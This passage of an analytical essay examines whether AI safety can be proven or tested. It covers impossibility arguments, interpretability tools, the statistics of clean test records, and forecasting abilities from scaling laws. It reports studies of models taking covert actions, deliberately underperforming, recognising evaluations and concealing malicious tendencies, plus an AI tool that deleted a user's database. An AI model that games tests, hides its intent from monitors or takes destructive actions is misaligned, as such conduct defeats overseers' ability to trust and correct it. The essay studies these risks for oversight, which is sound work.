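Proof by construction has worked for some conventional software. Alfonseca and colleagues mention train scheduling, and CSER mentions an operating system. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that it could work for a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty, because the restrictions that make proof possible would also make the machine useless for such work. Nobody has shown that the restrictions must have this effect. But developers currently produce language models by training them, not by assembling proven parts. In 2025, Melo and colleagues still described applying their method to language models as future work.

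### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) claims to have found a stronger barrier in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a paper from June 2026. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a checker could in principle determine whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but denies that this helps with a system that keeps changing. The paper is labelled a preprint and lists no journal, so there is no sign that independent experts have reviewed it.

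Gumbau Mezquita's first argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether the statement is true in all finite structures. He treats each possible arrangement of hardware as a finite structure and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. But these arrangements include computers of every finite size, even ones too big for the universe. He replies that a self-improving system might move to any of these next. A certificate could specify a maximum size, however, just as a lift has a maximum load. He is more persuasive when he argues that checking even a finite number of cases can take too much computation. Chess has a finite number of positions, about 10⁴⁴ on his figure, but no computer could work through them all.

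The second argument is about programs that change under a fixed rule, which turns each program into its next version. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for a large class of such rules, no algorithm can determine which programs keep the same safety status after the change. He then infers that no algorithm can determine whether a program known to be safe will still be safe in its next version. On this view, a system can have a lasting safety certificate only if it has stopped changing.

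That inference fails for the paper's own example, in which a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input. The modification makes the program answer only the input 0 and hang on all others, so every safe program becomes unsafe. An algorithm that always prints "no" would therefore correctly predict whether the modified program is safe. In this example, no algorithm can decide whether the original program was safe, but the inference starts from a program already known to be safe.

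No general checker can work for some other kinds of self-modification. Suppose the new version copies the old one's answers for inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reaches an input for which the old one would have answered zero, then hangs forever on that input and every later one. A program that always gives an answer then stays safe only if none of its answers is ever zero, and the halting problem rules out a general test for that. Developers who control what changes a system may make to itself could forbid such modifications, or stop the system after each change and check the new version. Gumbau Mezquita discusses both measures, but considers the first a sacrifice of generality and the second a sacrifice of speed. By his definition, a system that no longer changes is "narrow", even if it could do every human job. He also states that his result does not imply that self-modifying systems are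 unsafe.

### Predicting a smarter system

Another impossibility proof needs no computer science at all. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

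The second step is the weak one, because it assumes that people can predict a decision only if they could have reached it unaided. Someone with a copy of the system could predict its decision by running the copy with the same inputs and the same random numbers. A beginner with a second copy of a chess program can likewise predict every move the first copy makes without understanding any of them.

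Yampolskiy might answer that the copy is doing the predicting, and the method does have limits. The copy needs the inputs the original will receive, and nobody has all of those in advance for a system that acts in the world. People may also know exactly what a system is about to do without foreseeing the consequences. For example, they may read a thousand lines of clever code that it is about to run and not see the harm the code would cause.

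The second step also fails for less exact predictions, since knowing roughly what a system will achieve doesn't enable anyone to achieve it. Yampolskiy limits his claim to predicting specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance. The proof therefore shows only that an unaided person can't foresee every decision of a much smarter system, which almost follows from the meaning of "smarter". This would be equally true of a system whose workings people fully understood, so the proof doesn't support the claim that AI is unpredictable because it is a black box.

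*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) extends the argument from prediction to control. It quotes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, so one counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy agrees that developers can fully verify and control a program that plays noughts and crosses. He analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution for the hardest case would also cover the easier ones. That is a good reason to study the worst case when looking for a solution, but a proof that the worst case is unsolvable would not show that the easier cases are unsolvable.

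### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

As a novelist, Vinge found that a writer cannot work out what a character far cleverer than the writer would do. He concluded that the future beyond superhuman intelligence was largely unknowable. Yudkowsky and others drew a different lesson, usually illustrated with chess. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, knew that its moves would be aimed at winning, but they could not predict its next move. If they could have done so unaided, they would have been as good at chess as the machine.

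Suppose a spectator has a one in three chance of guessing each of a grandmaster's moves against a beginner. Over 40 moves, the chance of guessing them all is about one in 12 billion billion, but the spectator can be almost certain who will win. If a machine that picked legal moves at random replaced the grandmaster, its moves would be at least as hard to guess, but the spectator would expect the beginner to do much better. Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes the unpredictability of intelligence from that of noise. Contributors to Arbital, a website about AI alignment, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, use the term "Vingean uncertainty" to describe how an observer grows less confident about a system's exact actions but more confident about their outcome as the system becomes more capable.

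The fear that a superior system would defeat humanity is itself a prediction about the outcome, based on the system's aims and ability. Knowing such a system's goals may be a better guide than knowing its mechanism, just as a spectator could predict more from knowing that Deep Blue was trying to win than from a diagram of its circuits. In a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the values of very powerful beings would largely determine what the world came to look like, so someone who knew those values could predict a good deal.

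But one has to know the system's goals. Deep Blue's engineers programmed it to win, whereas training doesn't settle what a language model aims at, if it aims at anything. As Carlsmith pointed out, systems with quite different aims can pass the same test. Some prediction may still be possible without knowing the goal. The Arbital contributors imagine finding an alien machine full of superconducting cables. One could guess that it was built to move electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Yampolskiy goes further and holds that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals. If he is right, people can predict something important, though perhaps not comforting, about systems they don't understand.

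Chess is also an unusually favourable case, because only the result on the board counts. Outside chess, as Yampolskiy notes, any goal can be reached in countless ways, most of which have bad side effects. Crane could reasonably expect his AI tool to work on the difference between his two websites, but he could not predict from that what would happen to his database.

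## How well do developers understand their models, and can testing fill the gap?

Developers understand some things about their models very well and others hardly at all. The makers of the AI tool that deleted Jer Crane's database, for example, could presumably describe how they trained the model behind it and how often it completes standard programming tasks. They would have had much more trouble identifying the internal steps that led from Crane's request to the delete command, and even more trouble predicting what the tool would do at a company with unfamiliar systems. These are four levels of understanding: the training procedure, the performance statistics, the mechanism behind a particular behaviour, and the model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do in situations nobody has tried.

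The company that trains a model knows the training procedure almost completely. Amodei compares this to what people know about snowflakes and economies, whose principles they understand without knowing the details. Even this knowledge may be shrinking. In June 2026, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, published a warning in the journal *Science*. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they argue that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems in cycles that can outpace human understanding. They call this operational opacity, meaning that people can see the results but find it increasingly hard to explain what produced them.

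Developers also have good statistics on performance. They can measure how often a model solves a set of programming problems or refuses a dangerous request. Scaling laws, which the next section explains, let them forecast a model's average prediction error before they train it. But such figures hold only for the kinds of task measured. To predict what a model will do on other kinds of task, developers need some understanding of its mechanisms or much more testing.

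### Finding the parts

A neural network consists of small units called neurons, each of which produces a number as the network processes its input. In networks that recognise images, researchers found some neurons with an obvious function, such as one that detected cars partly from the wheels underneath. Amodei recalls that language models were much messier. Most of their neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas, because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and has to spread each concept over many of them, which researchers call superposition.

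A tool called a sparse autoencoder can partly undo the mixing. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activity of the first as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. The items, known as features, often correspond to something a person can name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the quantity that the autoencoder's training tries to make as small as possible. In words, it is:

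(difference between the real activity and the rewritten version)² + λ × (number of features in use)

The number λ sets the penalty for using another feature. If the penalty is too low, the rewritten version of the network is accurate but has too many features for anyone to follow, and if it is too high, the rewritten version is short but leaves out much of what the network was doing.

Anthropic used this method to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them. This is a very rough figure because the billion is a guess and researchers have no sharp definition of a feature. Features do affect behaviour. When Anthropic amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

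Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, supplies ready-made dictionaries of features for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. Each dictionary contains between about 16,000 and a million features and is designed to use only 10 to 150 of them at a time. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the release as a microscope for researchers who want to debug and audit models. Researchers still have to use the dictionaries to investigate particular behaviours, so covering every layer doesn't mean that every behaviour has been explained. McDougall and colleagues also built tools that follow features through all the layers of a network, but only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion weights. The size of these tools grows with the square of the number of layers, so they require a lot of computation for large models.

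### Tracing an answer through the network

Features are only parts, and an explanation also has to say how they work together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way to follow a single answer through a model:

1. Train a substitute for the parts of the network that process each word, using features in place of neurons.
2. Choose one prompt, and add a correction wherever the substitute's activity differs from the original's, so that both produce the same output.
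3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection.
4. Remove the weak contributions and group similar features by hand.
5. Suppress or swap some of the features in the original model, and see whether its output changes as the trace predicts.

The fifth step is essential, because the substitute could reach the same answer by a different route.

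*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a matching question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". So the model did use the intermediate step, although the trace also showed a shortcut alongside it.

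They also found signs that the model plans rhymes in advance when writing couplets, even though training rewards it for predicting one word at a time. After a line that ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written a word of the next line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed which final word was likely, but only if the researchers intervened at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned ahead or the tool had missed the plan.

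These are the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose the prompts themselves, so the figure is not an estimate of how much of the model's everyday behaviour the method can explain. Ameisen and colleagues give a more systematic figure for a small research model with 18 layers. Without the corrections from step 2, their best substitute chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. They excluded words that the original got wrong, which may have made the test easier, and words that it predicted with more than 80% confidence, which probably made the test harder.

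Much of the network also remains unexplained. The corrections have no interpretation, and the traces show what information moves from one word to another but not why it moves. A full trace of a short prompt can contain millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by only a fifth, but it often leaves hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. When Anthropic announced the work, researchers needed a few hours to understand one trace. Automated labelling is faster, but Birardi and Paulo point out in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* that researchers often do not check the labels by intervening in the model.

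The method does work outside Anthropic. Researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and the non-profit EleutherAI, have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools. It is less clear whether an explanation of one prompt applies to others. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) examines a task that the field has studied for years, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Earlier work had looked for the circuit that produces the answer, "Mary". The paper traced each prompt separately in three models and found no single circuit for the task, because the circuit changes with the structure of the sentence. These circuits fall into a small number of groups, so researchers may not need a new explanation for every sentence. But if a task this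 simple needs several explanations, a more complex behaviour, such as a tendency to delete databases, may need many more.

### Reading words the model has not said

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took a less detailed approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They didn't trace every step. They asked which words the activity in a given layer makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer they calculated an average over a thousand texts:

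J = average of (change in the network's final state ÷ small change in its state at this layer)

J is a large table of numbers, because each state consists of many numbers. To read a layer, researchers multiply its current activity by J and convert the result into words, as the network does with its final layer. This gives a ranked list of the words that this activity would, on average, make the model more likely to output. Averaging separates what the model is ready to output from what it happens to output in one particular text. The method is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table.

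In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While it counted, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the instruction nor the answer. In other cases, the lens showed that the model had noticed a bug in some code or spotted search results planted to manipulate it. The lens also showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" in a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code.

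The lens captures a part of the network's activity that Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and drew simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic adds that the model doesn't need the J-space to recall simple facts or use correct grammar. The J-space therefore seems to matter most for deliberate reasoning, which is where one would look for a plan to deceive. It also comes closer than the circuit traces to the compact description that Krakauer and colleagues said a language model might not have.

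But most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, and a harmful habit that runs without deliberation might not show up there. The basic lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues call it an approximate and incomplete tool. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the paper, reproduces a small example on an openly available model, which is a useful check but far from a full replication.

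### How much understanding is enough?

Amodei hopes that interpretability will eventually work like a medical scan that is very likely to detect problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. In April 2025 he bet that it would get there within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Unlike a developer examining a new model, however, these teams already knew that something was wrong with it.

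Others doubt that researchers will ever fully explain a large model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that these models are too complex to reduce to an explanation a person could grasp. They would rather study large patterns of activity across the network than build up an account from its smallest parts. Neel Nanda, who worked on Gemma Scope 2, takes a more moderate view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argues that neither interpretability nor testing is likely to give very high confidence that an advanced model is safe, but that interpretability is still worth having as one safeguard among several.

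Horvitz and West don't demand complete understanding either. TechRadar reports that they want people to keep enough insight for meaningful oversight, and that they consider partial understanding useful because it can reveal risks early. They also worry that AI agents, which increasingly communicate with one another, could drift away from language and reasoning that people can follow. A scan of a single model could miss this drift.

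How much understanding developers need depends on whether they want to catch a problem or rule one out. Suppose a tool can read 3% of a model's features and finds that the feature for "trick" is active while the model is reassuring a customer. That is worth knowing, whatever the other 97% contain. If the tool finds nothing suspicious, the developer has learned very little, because a dangerous tendency could easily involve features that the tool can't read. Interpretability is therefore currently much more useful for catching problems than for ruling them out. The assurance claim, that nobody can show a system is safe without understanding it, is about ruling them out.

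### What a clean test record proves

A developer who cannot read a model's dispositions from its mechanism can still try to measure them. The simplest method is to run the model many times and count the disasters. Suppose that it has an unknown probability p of causing one on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The probability of getting through n trials without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

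(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in 300 trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if there is one failure. That standard isn't excessive, because a service that handles 100 million tasks a day with a failure rate of one in a million would still have 100 disastrous failures daily.

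Three million trials would be out of the question for an aircraft but are feasible for some software. If each trial takes an hour and the developer runs 10,000 copies of the model at once, the series takes 300 hours, or less than two weeks. In practice, another program also has to judge the results. If that program misses half the disasters, the upper bound on the disaster rate doubles.

Independence is harder to achieve. A test designer might write a thousand scenarios and produce 3,000 slightly different versions of each. If the model's success depends mainly on the scenario, the number of independent trials is closer to a thousand than to three million, and the upper bound is about 0.3%. Strictly speaking, the count of trials starts again whenever the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools.

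The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose an agent behaves perfectly except when it finds a password to a live system, when it does something destructive one time in a hundred. The test designers didn't think of this situation, so the agent passes all three million trials. If 1% of its real tasks involve such a password, it will cause damage about once in every 10,000 tasks, a hundred times the rate the tests appeared to rule out. The rule of three's upper bound is valid only for the mix of tasks in the tests, which differs from the mix customers bring.

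### When the model recognises the test

In the password example, the tests differ from real use by accident. A model may also recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Amodei compares testing for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists, because the answers may be informative but are obviously unreliable.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. Training the models to reason about rules against such conduct reduced the rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. The evaluations were designed to provoke misconduct, so neither figure estimates how often it happens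 in ordinary use. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be undergoing an evaluation, and awareness of being tested made them take fewer covert actions. The researchers therefore could not rule out that this awareness caused some of the apparent improvement.

The rule of three shows how much this can weaken the evidence from testing. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Of three million clean trials, only the 300,000 it failed to recognise are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If it recognises every test, the trials give no upper bound. Nobody knows the actual percentage, but it is probably highest in tests for flagrant misconduct, because real users rarely leave incriminating emails where an AI agent will find them. Recognition could also make a model look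 worse than it is, since a model that takes a scenario for a game might do things it would not do in real use.

Developers could look for signs of recognition in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This takes little effort and needs no special tools, but it works only if the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its newest model had become harder to monitor.

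The Jacobian lens offers another way to check whether a model has recognised a test. In some evaluations, Gurnee and colleagues found "fake" and "fictional" among the words in the J-space, which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as artificial. When they removed those signals, it sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. This is more direct evidence than the model's own account, and it means researchers can use interpretability to make tests more informative even if nobody ever explains a whole model. However, the lens may miss some signs of recognition, and a model with part of its activity suppressed differs somewhat from the one customers will use.

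Horvitz and West recommend adding tests that better reflect real conditions. The most realistic trials are real tasks, and a popular service could complete three million of them within hours, but any disasters would then affect customers. A developer can reduce the harm by starting with a few users and giving the agent very limited permissions, although a good record under those restrictions is weaker evidence about what the agent will do without them.

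## Can a new model's abilities be predicted before it is trained?

The tests in the last section need a finished model. By then the developer has paid for the training, and its staff may already be using the model. An earlier forecast would help the developer decide whether the training is worth its cost, and would give outsiders time to prepare for a model that can, say, break into well-defended servers. Developers can very accurately forecast a new model's average error at predicting text, but working out what that error implies for particular abilities is much harder.

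### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's average prediction error to its size, the quantity of text it learns from and the computing power that goes into training. Researchers call this error the loss. It is the error score from the first section, averaged over a large body of text. If text and computing power are plentiful, the law takes a simple form:

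L(N) = (c ÷ N)ᵃ

Here N is the number of weights, and c and a are positive constants that researchers estimate by training small models. This curve is a power law, so each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by the same factor. If a were 0.08, the factor would be about 0.83. If a developer's models with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion weights had losses of 4.0, 3.3 and 2.8, the developer could expect a loss of about 2.3 from a model with 10 billion weights.

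Similar curves hold for text and computing power. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compare the three to ingredients in a chemical reaction, because a shortage of any one limits the result. The measurements they review stay very close to the curves over several orders of magnitude. The loss has a lower limit, since even a perfect predictor wouldn't know every next word, but that limit is hard to estimate.

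The loss is a coarse-grained quantity, like the blocks of cells in Israeli and Goldenfeld's automata. It summarises a model with billions of weights in one number, which follows a simple rule but omits most of what people want to know about the model.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic saw a paradox in developers being able to predict the loss while specific abilities sometimes appeared abruptly. Their clearest example was three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Every model with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of the sums right. The model with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

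They compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day. Any one task makes up a tiny part of the text a model learns to predict. Suppose one word in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the loss on those words falls from 5 to 0 as the model learns to add. The average loss across all words falls by only 0.00005, which nobody would notice on a graph.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, a looser test than the philosophers' definitions. They concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities simply by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with up to about 10²² arithmetic operations did no better than guessing,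 while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did substantially better.

One of their cases is a documented mistake by a developer. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. Google later trained a much larger model, PaLM, without the changes they had proposed, and it scored well above chance.

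Wei and colleagues also warned that the model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. Better training data can give a smaller model the same ability, so a forecast that an ability needs 100 billion weights may soon be out of date.

### The dispute over measurement

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and that a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer earns credit, the expected score is p¹⁰:

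| Probability of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

If each row represents a larger model than the one above, researchers who count wrong tokens will see steady progress, while those who count perfect answers will see almost nothing at first and then a steep rise. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, a model whose true score is 0.1% will get zero about nine times in ten and look completely unable to do the task.

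Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. The jumps disappeared when they counted token errors. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the abilities Wei had labelled emergent appeared under just two kinds of marking, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. They also created an "emergent" ability in a network that reconstructs images by counting a picture as correct only if its error fell below a cutoff.

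The 92% would be more informative if we knew how many of the tests used those two kinds of marking. But the arithmetic results are hard to dispute, and Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated them, warning that exact marking can hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss was already improving in small models whose scores had not yet risen.

However, users usually care about whole answers. A ten-digit total with one wrong digit can be out by billions, and a program for breaking into a server is little use to a criminal until every essential line works. A model's usefulness may therefore change suddenly even if the model improves gradually. Somebody tracking its accuracy per token could have predicted the change, but small errors in a per-token forecast become large errors in the forecast for whole answers. If the forecast accuracy for each token is between 85%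 and 95%, the forecast for perfect ten-token answers is between about 20% and 60%.

Some jumps in ability also remain when the scoring method changes. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* explicitly allows for this, and later work found cases. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU and a second exam benchmark, C-Eval, began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain point, even when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting right answers. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found the same on MMLU and on a test of common sense. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a network can't solve at a given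 difficulty without a minimum number of layers, so no scoring method could remove that threshold.

### The role of chance

Scaling studies usually train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit ones. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some networks having learned a general method and others mostly failing.

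As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually. Suppose the chance of success at four successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. Someone who trains one network at each size is most likely to see two failures and then two successes, and may conclude that the ability appears at the third size. Another researcher using different seeds could find the jump at a different size. Zhao and colleagues found that some seeds gave an abrupt curve and others a fairly smooth one.

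The two clusters remained under a continuous measure based on the loss, so marking alone doesn't explain them. The thresholds weren't entirely accidental either, because networks with one layer never learned the general method, while some with three layers suddenly could. But the minimum size for learning the method was well below the size at which most networks learned it.

Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took a finished model with half a billion weights, scrambled its last layer in 80 different ways and trained each version further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some versions scored near zero on MMLU because they couldn't answer in the required format, while others scored at least as well as guessing. All the versions of a model three times as large scored roughly as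 well as guessing or better. This method is an imperfect substitute for training from scratch, but if the largest models behave similarly, a forecast for an ability near its threshold can be at best a probability, and a company is unlikely to train its largest model 80 times to see how often the ability appears.

### From loss to test scores

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which predictability breaks down, examining five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They found that a forecast has to cover the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and one wrong answer 5%, while a larger model gives them 20% and 30%. The smaller model chooses correctly and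 the larger one doesn't, even though it gives the right answer twice the probability.

On about 90% of the ARC Challenge science questions, the probability that models assigned to the right answer closely followed training compute. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers compared the right answer only with the other options, and it fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong. The 2023 paper had used the Brier score to make jumps disappear, but using it here didn't make performance easier to predict, so removing a jump doesn't necessarily make a score predictable.

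These figures describe single questions, and an average over a whole benchmark can be steadier. But Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that benchmark averages are often hard to predict too. Of the 46 tasks they re-examined from an earlier study, only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to fit a simple law linking scores to the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret.

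The experimental setup also affected whether scores followed a clear trend. Two studies used the same training texts and the same test of common sense, but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. One found a clean trend, while the other found that scores rose and fell. Changing the text used to measure the loss can even reverse which of two sets of training data appears better.

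The 39% comes from one collection of tasks, and it counts a task as irregular if its scores follow an S-shaped curve. A better method might predict such curves, and Lourie and colleagues say that one may come. One promising regularity is that models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities once they reach the same loss, even if their size and design differ. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls this the perplexity-capability correspondence, after perplexity, another measure of prediction error. It helps a developer who keeps the data fixed, but developers often change their data to improve the next model. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which reviews the methods researchers have tried, still describes reliable prediction of test scores as a challenge.

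### Forecasting from models that still fail

If existing models already do fairly well on a task, developers can sometimes forecast how well much larger models will do on it. Snell and colleagues credit OpenAI with predicting GPT-4's performance on such tasks from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. When every existing model scores at chance, developers have no trend to extrapolate.

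Their solution was to teach the task to weak models and see how much teaching they needed. They took an openly available model with 3 billion weights at several stages of its training, before it could do the tasks. They then fine-tuned it, which means giving a model some extra training on a narrow task, with varying numbers of examples. The more examples it received, the earlier in its original training it began to succeed. A curve described the pattern:

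E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

E is the loss at which a model begins to succeed, D is the number of examples, and k, α and C are constants to estimate. To forecast when a model would succeed without being taught the task, the researchers set D to the small number of examples that a user might put in a prompt.

They then compared the forecasts with models of 7 and 13 billion weights. On all four benchmarks the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. Loss falls so slowly as models grow, however, that a gap of 0.1 can mean a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also forecast when Meta's LLaMA 2 family would begin to solve a set of difficult programming problems. They predicted that this would happen at a loss only 0.15 below that of the largest model, which has 70 billion weights, but a model would need about 325 billion weights to reach it. No larger LLaMA 2 model was available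 to check this.

On two of the benchmarks, their forecasts worked for models trained with up to about four times as much computing power as the models used to make the forecasts. On the other two, the limit was about twice as much. PaLM used about eight times as much as GPT-3, so even the best of these forecasts would not have covered that increase.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, reached much further by making the test easier. In the simplest version, they show the model part of a worked solution. A small model that never solves a problem unaided may solve it after reading 70% of the solution, so its scores reveal a trend. Leaving out limits at the top and bottom, their law is:

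accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

C is the logarithm of the model's size or training compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More help and more training compute have similar effects, so researchers can learn about large models without help by testing small models with a lot of it. They set H to zero for the forecast.

Their best-known case will probably be a family of models called Delphi, tested on school maths problems. The help came from a second model that could see the solution and influenced each word of the answer. Using Delphi models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, the researchers estimated the score of one trained with 10²³, a thousand times as many. Their estimate was within 3 percentage points of its true score, 25.9%. A standard scaling law's estimate was 13 points too low. Across several model families and harder tests, hints cut the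 median error from 21 points to 4.3.

However, all the larger models already existed, and the researchers chose the shape of their law after studying curves that included those models. Their main comparisons also leave out cases in which no model in a family scored above zero, which are the cases needed to check whether the method predicts abilities that don't appear. A forecast published before a new model is trained would be a harder test. The method also needs worked solutions, so it can't predict whether a model will prove a theorem that nobody has proved.

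Other researchers look for a warning during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, reports that some abilities in small models have a measurable precursor inside the network. Across 80 training runs, the precursor typically appeared about 84% of the way to the point where the ability emerged, so Howe could estimate when the ability would emerge by multiplying the precursor's time of appearance by 1.19. This rule then passed a blind test on five new runs. Five successes out of five are still compatible with a method that works only 55% of the time, and the preprint has a single author. The method also works only for abilities whose precursor is already known, but it could give a developer some warning in time to stop a run.

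### Broad trends and expert forecasts

Averages over many benchmarks are steadier than scores on single benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best score had recently been rising by about 15 points a year, and a later update with data to September 2026 put the rise at about 14. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Adding 15 points a year gives about 166 for September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

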